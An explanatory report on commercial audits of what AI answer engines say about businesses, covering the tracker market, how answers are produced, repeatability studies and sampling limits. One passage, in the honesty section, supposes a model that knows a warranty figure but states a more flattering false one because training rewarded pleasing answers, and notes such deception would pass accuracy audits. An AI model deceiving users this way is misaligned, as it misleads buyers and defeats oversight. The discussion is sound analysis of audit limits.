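# Commercial audits of what AI systems say about businesses and people, and whether they can serve as oversight

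## What commercial audits of AI answers are, and what oversight requires

A commercial audit of AI answers is a paid or self-interested check of what an AI system says about a particular business or person. These audits cover answer engines, which are chatbots such as ChatGPT and search features such as Google's AI Overviews that reply with a written answer where older search engines gave a list of links. A business's or person's AI representation is what an answer engine says about them when someone asks. The trade in checking these representations barely existed in 2024, but by November 2026 Gregorian's *AI Visibility Tools Directory* listed more than 200 products.

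Marketing departments are the main customers for these audits, and they want more sales. But if enough companies check what AI systems say about them, they might also help keep those systems truthful by catching false statements that no regulator or AI developer would notice.

### Sellers, customers and prices

Specialist trackers, search-marketing suites and public relations firms all sell these checks. A specialist tracker sends a set of questions to several answer engines on a schedule, stores the answers and counts what it finds in them. Profound, a New York company founded in 2024, raised $180 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $1.8 billion, according to *Profound raised $180m at a $1.8bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relied on Bloomberg's reporting. That was nearly double its February valuation, when Profound (2026) said it served more than 700 enterprises and over a tenth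 of the Fortune 500, in industries including consumer goods, finance, retail and pharmaceuticals. Promptwatch, a smaller company, reached €2 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) after twelve months and sells plans starting at $95, according to *Promptwatch* (Moraru, 2026), an article on a public relations trade site.

Firms that already sold tools for climbing Google's rankings have added AI answers to the same dashboards. Adobe bought one of them, Semrush, for about $1.9 billion, according to *Semrush Holdings $1.9 billion sale to Adobe*, published by Semrush's law firm, Davis Polk. Adobe (2026) closed the deal in April, and what it bought was mostly an ordinary search-marketing business. In its last annual results, Semrush (2026) reported $38 million in recurring revenue from "AI products" at the end of 2025, up from $4 million a year before.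 That was about 8 percent of its $471.4 million total. The share is approximate because the filing does not define "AI products" and at least $12 million of that revenue also counts towards Semrush's enterprise platform. By June, Adobe (2026) had combined Semrush's AI tools with its own in a single product for generative engine optimisation (GEO), which *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) defines as shaping content so that answer engines retrieve, cite or name it.

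Public relations and reputation firms sell to a different department of the same companies. PeakMetrics follows how stories spread through news and social media. In September 2026, it launched a service that tracks five chatbots for corporate communications teams, as *PeakMetrics tracks brand reputations across five top AI platforms* (Gillin, 2026) reported. *AI reputation management* (Jones, 2026), a contributed article, promotes Reputation Resolutions, which goes further by offering to correct what AI tools say about its clients.

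Prices vary a good deal with how much of the work the seller does. *GEO Services Cost* (Moraru, 2026) estimates that tracking software costs from $29 to more than $1,000 a month and an agency from $10,000 to more than $50,000. Gregorian gives $3,000 to $10,000 a month for agency fees and subscriptions together. His range is lower than Moraru's, even though his company sells a cheap alternative and he has an incentive to make agencies look expensive.

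Estimates of the whole market come from firms that sell market reports, and they deserve little trust past the first digit. Dimension Market Research puts worldwide spending on GEO at $1.09 billion for 2026, a figure quoted in Superlines' *GEO market size statistics*. Global Info Research's *Global Generative Engine Optimization (GEO) Services Market 2026* puts it at $1.14 billion for 2025. The firms disagree more than these totals suggest. Dimension counts both "solutions" and services and attributes 79.2 percent to solutions, which leaves about $230 million for services. Global Info Research counts services alone and finds five times as much for the year before. About a billion dollars a year is a fair guess at the order of magnitude. Most of that money pays for rewriting web pages and placing articles, and neither estimate isolates what companies spend on finding errors.

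### How an answer engine arrives at a statement about a company

An answer engine has no file on each company that it opens when a question comes in. Its statements draw on two sources.

One source is training, in which developers adjust a language model's internal numbers until it predicts well how a very large body of text, much of it from the web, continues. The model retains what the text said about a company only as a tendency to produce certain words after certain others. This tendency is usually sound when thousands of documents agree about a firm, but the model still produces a fluent sentence from much less evidence when only a handful mention it. The text also stops at a certain date, so the model learns nothing about later events from training.

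The other is retrieval, in which the system looks up web pages when a user asks a question and writes the answer from them. The system first determines whether to search. If it does search, it turns the user's question into one or more search queries, fetches pages, and passes their text to the model along with the question. The model then writes an answer and may cite some of the pages. Products differ at each step. Jones writes that Perplexity searches for every answer, while ChatGPT searches when a question seems to need current information.

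PeakMetrics lets each model search the web and records whether it did. Gillin notes that there are citations to analyse only when the model searched. An answer that comes from training alone has no citations that could help trace an error. Even when a model searches, its citations are an incomplete record of what it retrieved. In a count given by Rijo, ChatGPT cited 3.1 percent of the 3,554 pages it had retrieved, or about 110. The uncited pages may also have shaped the wording.

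Four kinds of failure follow from this machinery.

- Stale facts. A model trained before a company changed its prices may go on giving the old ones, and retrieval can bring back an old page as easily as a new one. PeakMetrics told Gillin of a customer that found false information about a cinema chain in AI answers and traced it to an outdated page on the customer's own website.
- Confusion of similar names. Two firms called Summit Roofing, in different states, may share one set of complaints in the model's output. Jones gives the personal version, in which a chatbot attaches a namesake's arrest to the wrong man.
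- Invention. The model produces a specific claim, such as a founding date or a lawsuit, that no source contains. It does so because its training rewards a likely continuation, and a likely sentence about a company need not be a true one.
- Faithful repetition of a false page. Here retrieval and writing both work as designed, and the page is wrong. Sometimes the author of the page intended that. In Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026), Xiyang Hu of Arizona State University explained how outsiders can manipulate chatbot results.

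Reputation firms tend not to mention that AI systems can invent claims. Jones says that AI tools "don't invent your reputation" and that whoever fixes the sources fixes the answer. This suits a firm that sells source fixes, and it is true only of errors that come from a source. The cinema chain's error came from a page that somebody could edit, but an invented lawsuit has no source page to correct. A company can publish a denial and hope the AI system retrieves it, but only the developer can change the model.

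### Visibility, favourability and accuracy

An auditor can measure at least three things in AI answers. AI visibility is how often a brand is mentioned or cited in the answers to a set of questions. Favourability is how positively the answers describe the brand. Accuracy is whether the statements in the answers are true.

Suppose a shopper asks an answer engine which electric bicycle to buy for commuting. It recommends Marlpit Bikes, a firm made up for this example, as the best choice for the money, and adds that Marlpit builds its bicycles in Leeds and guarantees the battery for five years. But Marlpit moved production abroad two years ago and guarantees the battery for only two years. Another shopper gets a different answer, which advises against Marlpit because it recalled 3,000 bicycles over battery fires. The recall did happen.

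| Answer | Visibility | Favourability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends Marlpit, built in Leeds, five-year guarantee | Named first | High | Both factual claims false |
| Advises against Marlpit because of the recall | Named | Low | True |

If the marketing department's dashboard shows only the first two columns, the false answer looks like the better one. Adding the third column reverses the order. Marlpit also has the least reason to complain about the false answer, because both of its mistakes are flattering errors, meaning false statements that benefit the party described. If the answer had given a one-year guarantee, that would have been a harmful error, and someone at Marlpit would probably have complained.

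Most products stop at the first two columns. Linehan's *15 of the Best AI Visibility Tools* lists what each product analyses, and for 12 of the 15 that is brand visibility. The rest measure website traffic from AI, visits by AI crawlers, and the concepts that models associate with a brand. Linehan works for Ahrefs, whose own products are on the list, but a vendor has little reason to understate what these products do. Gregorian describes a similar typical dashboard, which shows the number of mentions last week, the percentage of positive sentiment, and a competitor's lead in share of voice. PeakMetrics scores answers on criteria that the customer defines, and Gillin's examples are favourability, trust, competitive positioning, purchase intent and "message adoption". Message adoption measures whether answers associate the brand with a message it wants to spread, such as sustainability, so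 a company with a poor environmental record could score very well on it.

Waikay and BrandRank are exceptions. Waikay builds a structured set of facts about a brand, extracts the claims that models make about it, and lets the user mark the false ones. Gregorian singles out BrandRank, which has a module that flags misinformation. But of the 15 products Linehan covers, only Waikay has factual accuracy as its main selling point.

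The reason is probably cost more than indifference. To measure visibility, software only has to find a name in a text. To measure favourability, it has to tell praise from blame, which language models do cheaply. Measuring accuracy requires a reference answer, the statement that the auditor treats as correct, for every claim in every reply. Software can't tell from the chatbot's answer how long Marlpit's guarantee actually lasts, so someone who knows has to supply that information. In practice this is the client, which makes the client both the subject of the audit and the authority on its results.

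Another weakness of all three measures is that any score rests on a sample, sometimes a very small one, because an answer engine can respond differently to the same question a minute later.

### Truthfulness and honesty

Even a perfect accuracy score would not show whether a system is honest. *Truthful AI* (2021), a paper by Owain Evans and colleagues on what standards society should set for the statements of AI systems, distinguishes honesty from truthfulness. A truthful system avoids stating falsehoods, while an honest one states what it believes, where "belief" means whatever inside the system plays the part that belief plays in a person.

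An honest system says false things when its information is wrong, and a dishonest one can say something true by contradicting wrong information.

The answer engine may have given the five-year guarantee because it retrieved an old page from Marlpit's site and nothing in the system pointed to another figure. The statement would then be false but honest. It would be both false and dishonest if the model's internal state carried the correct figure but the model gave a more pleasing one because training had rewarded answers that please shoppers. An auditor who has Marlpit's warranty terms will mark the answer wrong in both cases, because the sentence on the screen is the same.

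An investigator needs more than the answer itself to tell the cases apart. Access to the model's internal workings might be enough. A designed experiment might also work, if it asks for the same fact under different incentives and checks whether the answers change with the incentive. The experiment would draw evidence about honesty from outputs, but only indirectly, and it requires many answers and a theory of why they differ. A commercial tracker uses neither method; it submits the client's questions and scores the replies one at a time.

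Evans and colleagues saw this as a reason to build standards around truthfulness. A court or regulator can check a statement against the facts without first settling what a machine believes, or whether it believes anything. Their main target was what they called negligent falsehoods, rather than every mistake. These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known that. Misstating a guarantee printed on the manufacturer's current website could qualify. Commercial audits therefore check truthfulness, which is easier to govern, but a system that got the facts about businesses right would pass all of them even if it deceived its users.

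### Police patrols and fire alarms

The idea that interested parties can do a supervisor's work is much older than chatbots. In their 1984 article *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz responded to a common complaint that the United States Congress neglected its duty to oversee federal agencies. They argued that critics were looking for one kind of oversight and missing another.

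McCubbins and Schwartz called the kind of oversight the critics had in mind "police patrols." On its own initiative, Congress uses hearings, field visits and studies to examine a sample of an agency's actions, hoping to find and deter violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress does very little searching itself. It sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse the agency of violating the law's purposes, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

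McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms. A patrol spends most of its time on conduct that troubles nobody, and because it only samples, it misses violations that do trouble people. An alarm directs attention to conduct that someone feels harmed by, and the people who sound it bear much of the cost. They also conceded that fire alarms favour the concerns of individuals and organised groups over those of the public.

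In a police patrol of answer engines, a regulator or an AI company's own staff would check the replies to a sample of questions. The fire-alarm version is distributed oversight, in which many separate parties each watch what concerns them, without a central inspector.

There is a good case for having the party described check the answers. The hard part of any accuracy check is getting the reference answer, and that party usually has it already. Marlpit knows how long its guarantee runs. A central inspector would have to find out, do the same for millions of other firms, and repeat the work when the facts changed. The party described also has a reason to check, since a false statement about a recall can cost it sales the same week. And it pays for the checking itself, so the public doesn't have to. Gillin reports that PeakMetrics's customers typically monitor hundreds of questions each, and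 no central inspector with a plausible budget would ask that many about a single cinema chain.

But Congress had given the complainants McCubbins and Schwartz described a rule to cite, an office to complain to and some prospect of a remedy. A commercial tracker sends its alert to the client. When a Waikay user marks a claim as false, the mark serves, in Linehan's words, as "an internal reminder to take further action", and the product doesn't specify what action or with whom. A firm that gains from an error also has no reason to report it. And a firm that sells audits has to keep its clients happy, a conflict of interest that congressional complainants did not have in quite this form.

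How much oversight a given arrangement supplies therefore depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Coverage: whose AI representations does anyone check? Payment selects for companies with marketing budgets. A corner shop or a private citizen may have nobody watching, and so may a subject that belongs to no one, such as the safety of a whole class of products.
2. Detection: which errors does the check find? A visibility score can miss all of them. An accuracy check finds what its reference answers cover and its questions happen to elicit, and may still pass over flattering errors if nobody is looking for them.
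3. Independence: does the checker gain or lose by what it finds? This bears on the choice of questions and on the reference answers as much as on the final verdict.
4. Reporting: whom does the checker tell? It might be the client alone, the AI company, a court, a regulator or the public. Telling the AI company about a specific false answer, which lawyers call notice, can change that company's legal position.
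5. Correction: what changes afterwards? The repair may reach one web page, one answer, or the process that produced the error and others like it.

The cinema chain's case shows that even a successful audit can meet some requirements of oversight better than others. As a paying customer, the chain had coverage, and the check detected a plain factual error. Independence hardly mattered because the chain wanted the truth told. The finding went to the chain, which could act on it and corrected its own page. Any answer engine that retrieves the page again can pick up the correction, but the correction doesn't change what a model already learned from the old version in training.

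## The SparkToro and Gumshoe test of how repeatable AI answers are

In January 2026, Rand Fishkin and Patrick O'Donnell published a test of whether AI systems answer the same question consistently enough for anyone to measure the answers. Fishkin runs SparkToro, an audience-research company in Seattle, and O'Donnell co-founded Gumshoe, a Seattle company that sells AI tracking. The test was about marketing, but it also matters for oversight because a tracker can't detect a false statement that doesn't appear in the answers it samples.

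### From prompt to alert

A tracker chooses prompts, runs them, extracts names or claims from the answers, scores them, averages the scores and alerts the client. Errors can enter at every step.

Trackers have to make up their own prompts, because AI companies don't show them what people type. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, point out that answer engines have no equivalent of Google's Search Console, which gives website owners data on the searches that lead to their pages. According to *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026), the commercial tracker Ranqo uses the language model Claude Sonnet to write prompts from the brand's category, keywords, location and recent market research. By default the prompts leave out the brand's name, to test whether an engine mentions the brand unasked. This suits a visibility score but makes a poor accuracy check. For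 Marlpit, the made-up bicycle firm, such a tracker would ask which electric bicycle is best for commuting, not how long Marlpit guarantees its batteries, so it would catch the false five-year guarantee only if an engine happened to mention it.

The tracker can run its prompts in the app or website that customers use, or through a developer interface (API), which lets a program query the model directly. An API is easier to automate, but its answers may differ from the app's, and without a search tool the model answers from its training alone.

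Extracting information from AI answers is difficult to do accurately. Schulte and colleagues searched each answer for the names on a fixed list of brands, and they warn that this misses abbreviations and can count ordinary words as brands. Their list includes a shoe company called On and a phone company called Salt. Cited sources can also be misclassified. Żatuchin (2026), in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, examined about 23,000 citations from Google's Gemini, many of which went through redirect links that hid the real website. The original labels marked one citation as a company's own site, and correcting for the redirects raised the number to 1,477. An accuracy check is harder still because it has to extract whole claims. If Marlpit guarantees its frames for five years and its batteries for two, the software might attach the five years to the battery and record an error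 that the engine never made.

The language model that rates favourability makes mistakes that look just like changes in the answers. Averaging the ratings also hides rare answers. If one answer in 100 claims that Marlpit has gone bankrupt and the other 99 praise it, the average favourability barely changes.

Alerts can also go off when nothing has changed. Suppose Marlpit's true rate of appearance stays at 40 percent and the tracker collects 100 answers a week. The figures for two successive weeks will still differ by ten points or more about one time in six, by chance alone. The client can set a higher threshold to reduce false alarms, but will then miss more real changes.

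### What the volunteers found

Fishkin and O'Donnell recruited 600 volunteers to paste 12 prompts into ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI Overviews, or Google's AI Mode when no overview appeared, in November and December 2025. The prompts asked for recommendations in categories such as chef's knives, headphones, cancer hospitals, Volvo dealers around Los Angeles and science fiction novels. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports 2,961 answers, with each prompt run 60 to 100 times on each platform. Fishkin said in SparkToro's *Office Hours* (2026), a recorded talk about the study, that his chief of staff then merged variant names by hand, so that the "Victorinox Pro" and the "Victorinox Fibrox Pro" counted as one knife.

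On ChatGPT and Google, the chance of getting the same list of brands twice was below 1 in 100, and the chance of getting it in the same order was about 1 in 1,000. Claude was slightly more likely to repeat a list but less likely to repeat it in the same order.

Fishkin also said that a user would have to ask Google's AI 124 times to get the same list twice, and 1,429 times to get the same order. This probably misreads the result. Those numbers are 1 divided by 0.81 percent and by 0.07 percent, which look like the shares of *pairs* of answers that matched. A hundred answers make 4,950 pairs. If one pair in 124 matches, about 40 of those pairs will match, so a repeat should appear long before the 124th question.

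Requiring an exact match is a strict test, especially when answers vary in length. Some answers named two or three brands and others ten or more, and two answers that shared nine brands counted as different if one of them added a tenth.

How often a brand appeared was much steadier. City of Hope, a cancer hospital, appeared in 69 of 71 ChatGPT answers, though it was listed first in only a third of them. The marketing agency SmartSites appeared in 85 of 95 Google answers. The number of available options made a large difference. Across all three platforms, the answers named only nine Volvo dealers (the area has eleven) but more than 200 science fiction novels. Fishkin concluded that a brand's rank in an AI answer means nothing, but that its frequency over many runs is reasonable to measure.

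Those runs all used identical wording, but real users phrase their requests differently. The researchers asked 142 people to write their own prompt for the same task, finding headphones for a relative who travels. The prompts had an average similarity of 0.081, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Gumshoe then ran them through seven families of models and got 994 answers, which works out to one run per prompt per family. Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55 to 77 percent of the answers. Fishkin had expected chaos, but said the frequencies looked almost the same as when one prompt ran a hundred times. This is decent evidence that a tracker can estimate visibility without knowing users' exact words, at least in a market with a couple of dozen brands. When the researchers repeated the exercise with brand-design agencies, of which there are thousands, the frequencies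 were much lower.

Gumshoe stood to gain from these conclusions because it reports frequencies, not ranks. Fishkin disclosed the partnership and said he had started out believing that AI tracking was pointless. He also said SparkToro had no stake in the matter. That slightly understated its interest, because he said in the same talk that the company had launched a feature the night before that suggests prompts for customers to put into their trackers. The researchers published their raw data, so others can redo the counts.

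SparkToro and Gumshoe counted only names, which is the more serious limit for oversight. MediaPost's *AI Brand Recommendations* notes that they did not collect data on how the answers described each brand. The test therefore does not show whether City of Hope's 69 appearances came with accurate or invented accounts of its treatments.

### Later repeat tests

Later tests found more consistent answers, though they still varied. Starting in February 2026, an employee of the search-marketing company Ahrefs put five questions to ChatGPT's website more than 100 times each. Detailed's *AI Search Response Consistency* reports that 23 percent of answers contained exactly the same brands and 7 percent had them in the same order, far above the SparkToro figures. On average, 86 percent of the brands in one answer also appeared in another. One of the five questions, about accounting software, raised the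 averages. The tester also started a new conversation each time from the same country, while the SparkToro volunteers used their own accounts and settings, which may have added variation. Because the two tests asked different questions, their results don't show how much of the gap each cause explains.

Detailed also had a model rate the text around six brands and found the tone 88 percent consistent. But as Detailed acknowledges, AI tools are nearly always positive about what they recommend, so a consistent tone is likely.

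Schulte and colleagues, at the University of St. Gallen, separated random variation from change over time. The lead author is also affiliated with a company, Aurora Intelligence. They put questions about four Swiss markets to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity every day for about six weeks, then repeated each prompt up to ten times in quick succession. They measured overlap by dividing the number of brands two answers share by the number that appear in either, so two lists of five with three names in common score 3/7, or 43 percent. Brand overlap averaged 45 to 59 percent from one day to the next and 33 to 48 percent between runs within 24 hours. If changes to the web or the models were the main cause, answers a day apart should have differed more than answers from the same day. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from the engines' built-in randomness.

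They recommend at least seven runs per prompt per day, which in their data brought the standard error of a brand's frequency below ten percentage points. That can't hold for every brand, because seven independent runs leave a standard error of about 19 points for a brand that appears in half of all answers.

Two other researchers tried to work out how many runs are enough, and neither found a number that works everywhere. One of them, Sielinski (2026), ran 200 questions about running gear through OpenAI's search product in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*. Tom's Guide received 9.5 percent of the citations and Runner's World 6.0 percent, but the 95 percent intervals were 5.5 to 12.5 and 4.0 to 8.0, so the lead could be noise. His follow-up paper examined how many answers it takes for a ranking of sources to stabilize. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Visibility Rankings Aren’t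 Stable*, it took between 33 and 94 answers with citations, depending on the engine and topic, and in 3 of 30 tests the ranking never stabilized.

In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) offers a formula instead. Let V be the variance between different questions' true scores and R the variance between runs of the same question. After n runs, the reliability of the scores is V / (V + R/n), the share of the observed differences that is real. Setting this to 0.8 gives n = 4R/V, and an auditor can estimate R and V from a small pilot. Across 250 quite different questions, one or two runs were enough. For five versions of a single question about gifts, five runs gave a reliability of only 0.27, so by the formula it would take about 54 runs to reach 0.8. But the 95 percent interval for that reliability is 0 to 0.52, too wide to establish how many runs are needed. An earlier version of the paper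 recommended fixed numbers of runs, but Żatuchin withdrew them because a step in the analysis had replaced the study's data with synthetic data.

Sielinski's company, IQRush, and Żatuchin's, Rankfor.AI, both sell AI tracking. The two therefore have a commercial interest in advising people to run more prompts, but the arithmetic supports their advice.

### The odds of catching a rare falsehood

Suppose Marlpit appears in 40 of 100 answers. If the runs are independent, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The 95 percent interval for Marlpit's true frequency extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 30 to 50 percent. Gumshoe has published a similar calculation for its own product, which Fishkin described in the SparkToro talk. Ten prompts in seven phrasings on seven models give 490 answers and a margin of five points, and twenty such passes reduce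 the margin to one point. These margins apply to the seven models pooled together. A client who wants a figure for one model has only 70 answers from a single pass, and a margin of about 12 points.

A marketing department can work with margins like these, and a few runs will expose a common error. Five runs have a 97 percent chance of showing a mistake that occurs in half of all answers, such as an old price that every engine repeats.

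Repeated runs can still miss a rare error. Suppose 1 percent of answers about Marlpit claim that it has gone bankrupt. Each run has a 99 percent chance of missing the claim, so the probability that it appears at least once in n runs is 1 − 0.99^n.

| Runs | Chance of seeing a falsehood found in 1% of answers | Chance if it is in 0.1% of answers | Highest rate still plausible if no run shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
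| 30 | 26% | 3% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 3% |
| 299 | 95% | 26% | 1% |

A tracker on Ranqo's daily schedule sends each prompt to each engine about 30 times a month. In that time, it would have a 26 percent chance of recording the bankruptcy claim on a given engine. If 10,000 people asked the same engine that question, about 100 of them would read that Marlpit had gone bankrupt.

The last column of the table, which uses 95 percent confidence, shows how little a clean report proves. After 100 runs with no false answer, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, or 300 people in 10,000. The software or a person also has to recognise a false answer when it appears. If they do so half the time, the chance of catching the bankruptcy claim in 299 runs falls from 95 to 78 percent.

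### What a tracker cannot sample

The formula also assumes that the tracker's runs are a fair sample of the answers users get. The API is the first of several reasons to doubt this.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the matching APIs. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent both the same questions within seconds of each other. Across nine benchmarks and seven systems, the API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average and 2.1 points more consistent. Consumer chatbots add hidden instructions to every conversation, so the researchers added publicly circulated versions of these instructions to the API requests. This made the API about as inconsistent as the chatbot but left the accuracy gap almost unchanged. Changing the API's other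 settings didn't reliably close the gap either. Some of it may exist because the companies serve slightly different models through the chatbot and the API, which outsiders can't check.

A tracker that uses the API may therefore make an engine look somewhat more accurate than it is for customers. But the 3.4 points can't be used as an estimate of the gap for questions about businesses, because the benchmarks tested things like school mathematics and general knowledge, and Wang and colleagues switched off memory and, as far as they could, web search. Customers usually have both, and an engine finds most new information about a firm through search.

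The gap between API and web answers can go in either direction and can change quickly. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how strongly chatbots endorsed pseudo-science. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web. In November 2025, a version of Grok 4.1 scored over 70 on both. Three months later, its web average had fallen to 5.5 but its API score was still 75, so anyone monitoring it only through the API would have missed the drop.

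Some consumer features have no API version to test. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT's health service, which turns on automatically when it detects a personal health question and can draw on the user's medical records. A clinic that checks its reputation through the API would miss whatever ChatGPT tells patients through that service.

Testing in the real app solves only part of the problem, because the tracker still has to invent the questions. Synthetic questions tend to cover a subject more evenly than real ones. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared the two for a system that answered questions about things like class schedules and exam deadlines. Real users kept asking about the same few pages. Returning the five most popular pages, whatever the question, scored 0.545 on the real questions and 0.233 on the synthetic ones. A tracker with evenly spread prompts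 could give Marlpit a good score even if the engine was wrong about the one thing most buyers ask about.

Style also varies by product. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), only 21 percent of 1,000 real queries to a Danish system were well-formed sentences. Chatbot users, however, seem to be moving away from keywords. In *Are You Picking the Prompts for AI Tracking Without Observing Real Customers*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive compared user studies from July 2025 and June 2026. It found that keyword-style prompts had fallen from 18 to 3 percent, while the average number of personal details per prompt had risen from 0.36 to 1.24. The agency admits that the data are messy and come from only seven studies. But if the trend is real, prompts without personal details are becoming less like what people type.

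The headphone test suggests that none of this matters much for which big brands get a mention. It is weaker evidence about smaller firms or about facts. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), a study of Italian queries sent from Rome, found that describing the user to the engine weakened its preference for popular brands. All three user profiles had this effect, two of them significantly. Memory can supply the same kind of description without the user typing it. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), researchers had people paste 13 questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, with their usual memory and personalisation, because tests on a blank account leave those out. Location matters too, and Schulte and colleagues caution that their results, collected from Swiss servers, may not hold in other countries.

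Small businesses may be the hardest to audit. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that sources varied much more across repeated queries about smaller communities than about larger ones. If the same is true of companies, a corner shop needs more runs than Bose to get an equally reliable result, and has less money to pay for them.

Only the AI companies have records of users' real conversations. Suppose the bankruptcy claim appears every time a user mentions living near Marlpit's old factory in Leeds, and never otherwise. If 1 percent of users mention this, 100 of every 10,000 users read the claim. A tracker whose prompts never mention Leeds would miss the claim whether it ran them 299 times or 3,000.

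## Ranqo and Seer Interactive data on who is checked and what errors are found

A tracker monitors only the companies that have signed up for it, however often it repeats its prompts. The tracker Ranqo has published figures on its customers. In *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale*, its co-founder Pratyush Kumar analysed 102,025 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude and Grok that Ranqo collected for 102 brands between March and May 2026.

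### Which companies get tracked

Kumar sorted the brands by hand into three tiers of prominence. For each brand, he counted how many answers in the first round of tracking mentioned it, excluding answers to prompts that contained its name.

| Tier | How a brand qualifies | Brands | Answers that mention it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, such as Nike and Samsung | Long Wikipedia article, recent coverage in major newspapers, and a stock listing, late-stage funding or large revenue | 11 | 73% | 60–84% |
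| 2, such as Klaviyo and Olipop | Wikipedia article and substantial venture funding, or a top-three position in a country or region | 36 | 44% | 36–51% |
| 3 | Everyone else with a website | 55 | 11% | 4–20% |

The result is partly circular because Kumar used Wikipedia and press coverage to define the tiers, and language models learn about brands from much the same material. He acknowledges this and says the figures show the size of an expected effect.

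Ranqo's customers are a poor sample of businesses in general. They skew towards software, financial technology and Indian consumer brands, and 47 of the 102 are prominent enough for the top two tiers. Even the smallest has a website and someone who cared enough about chatbots to sign up. Most firms are not like this, and there are a great many of them. For example, *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) uses official US registers that list 17,155 investment advisers and 14,693 nursing homes.

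Which engines get checked also depends on what the customer pays for. Ranqo checks Claude and Grok only for customers on its agency plan. Among brands tracked for at least two weeks, 101 had data for ChatGPT, 25 for Claude and 11 for Grok. Grok's answers could have repeated false claims about most of Ranqo's customers every day without Ranqo recording them.

The archive also holds little to fact-check. Its 102,025 answers contain about 15,800 brand mentions, so at least 84 percent of the answers don't name the brand Ranqo was tracking. Ranqo doesn't record whether statements about brands are true, and its ratings of their tone are unreliable. Where an engine mentioned a brand at least three times in reply to the same prompt, the rating flipped between positive and negative in 45.5 percent of cases, though some of the flips may be rating mistakes.

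In *The Popular Get More Popular*, researchers at the Politecnico di Milano, who don't sell a tracker, found a similar bias towards well-known names. They measured a brand's popularity by how often Italians search for it on Google. They drew 80 shopping questions from real search keywords in insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. They asked three AI engines each question ten times, with and without web search and with and without a description of the buyer, and collected 19,200 answers. Among 1,176 brands, the most popular fifth got 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions and citations as the average brand in the same sector on the same engine.

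Web search did not reduce the bias. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without web search and 0.89 more with it. The real gap is probably wider, because the analysis included only brands that some engine had mentioned at least five times, which left out firms that engines never mention.

The Milan researchers also ran an experiment to separate the effect of a brand's name from that of its web page's quality. They gave four models five product pages to rank and changed only one of the pages. That page's average rank was 3.21 under its real brand and product name and 3.65 under invented names. Rewriting its text in ways that GEO guides recommend, without changing any facts, moved it by about 0.02 places. A new company therefore starts at a slight disadvantage even with an excellent page, and better wording does little to help.

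Language affects coverage too, because engines cite different sources in different languages, and a company that audited only its English answers would miss these differences. Żatuchin's audit of cited sources, published in June 2026 and revised in November, covers 167,551 citations in answers about 128 brands in 13 languages. In the largest part of the data, which covers 66 brands mostly from the Nordic and Baltic countries and central Europe, 3,863 websites account for 80 percent of the citations and more than 17,000 others account for the rest. Wikipedia was the most cited site in 11 of 12 languages. The exception was Lithuanian, where the most cited domain belonged to a business newspaper and also hosts a separate site called Rekvizitai.

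Żatuchin chose the brands for research purposes, so they aren't representative of businesses in those countries. He also counted citations without checking whether the cited pages were accurate or supported the answers. The June version reported that 85.7 percent of citations were to sites other than the brands' own. He withdrew that figure because he could not reproduce it, and now reports that 82.4 percent were to sites outside a looser category of brand-associated sites.

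### What Seer found in answers about itself

Seer Interactive's *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time* describes how the marketing agency checked the accuracy of AI answers about itself. Someone at Seer had asked several models what people say about working with the agency, and most of them mentioned high turnover among account managers. Seer traced the claim to one client review from 2018. It had found the claim by accident, so it wondered what else it had missed.

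Seer listed 87 attributes of its own business, including its founding year, offices, executives, services and working methods. It wrote 1,562 prompts about them and ran the prompts on six platforms between 1 May and 9 June 2026. Averaged across the platforms, 66 percent of the 28,123 responses were accurate, 2.8 percent were inaccurate and 31.2 percent gave no answer.

The 2.8 percent error rate is a share of all responses, including those that gave no answer. Only 68.8 percent of responses contained an answer, so a user who gets one faces a 4.1 percent chance that it is wrong (2.8 divided by 68.8). This matches Seer's other headline figure, that the platforms were right 95.9 percent of the time when they answered.

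| Platform | No answer | Wrong, of all responses | Wrong, of responses with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 27.1% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Claude | 46.3% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Google AI Mode | 24.1% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Perplexity | 29.2% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemini | 28.2% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Google AI Overviews | 28.0% | 5.7% | 7.9% |

The best-performing platform depends on whether errors are measured as a share of all prompts or only of answered prompts. Claude gave the fewest wrong answers per prompt, but only because it so often gave no answer. ChatGPT was slightly more reliable on the prompts each platform answered.

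"No answer" is also a broader category than the title suggests. Seer defines it as declining to answer or telling the user to ask the company, but it put 80.3 percent of responses to comparative prompts in this category. Its example is a question about marketing agencies in Philadelphia, which the engine answered with a long list that didn't include Seer. Seer doesn't give the mix of prompt types, but its averages imply that about a third of the responses were to comparative prompts. Those would account for about 27 of the 31.2 percentage points. On questions about Seer itself, engines seem to have given no answer about 7 percent of the time.

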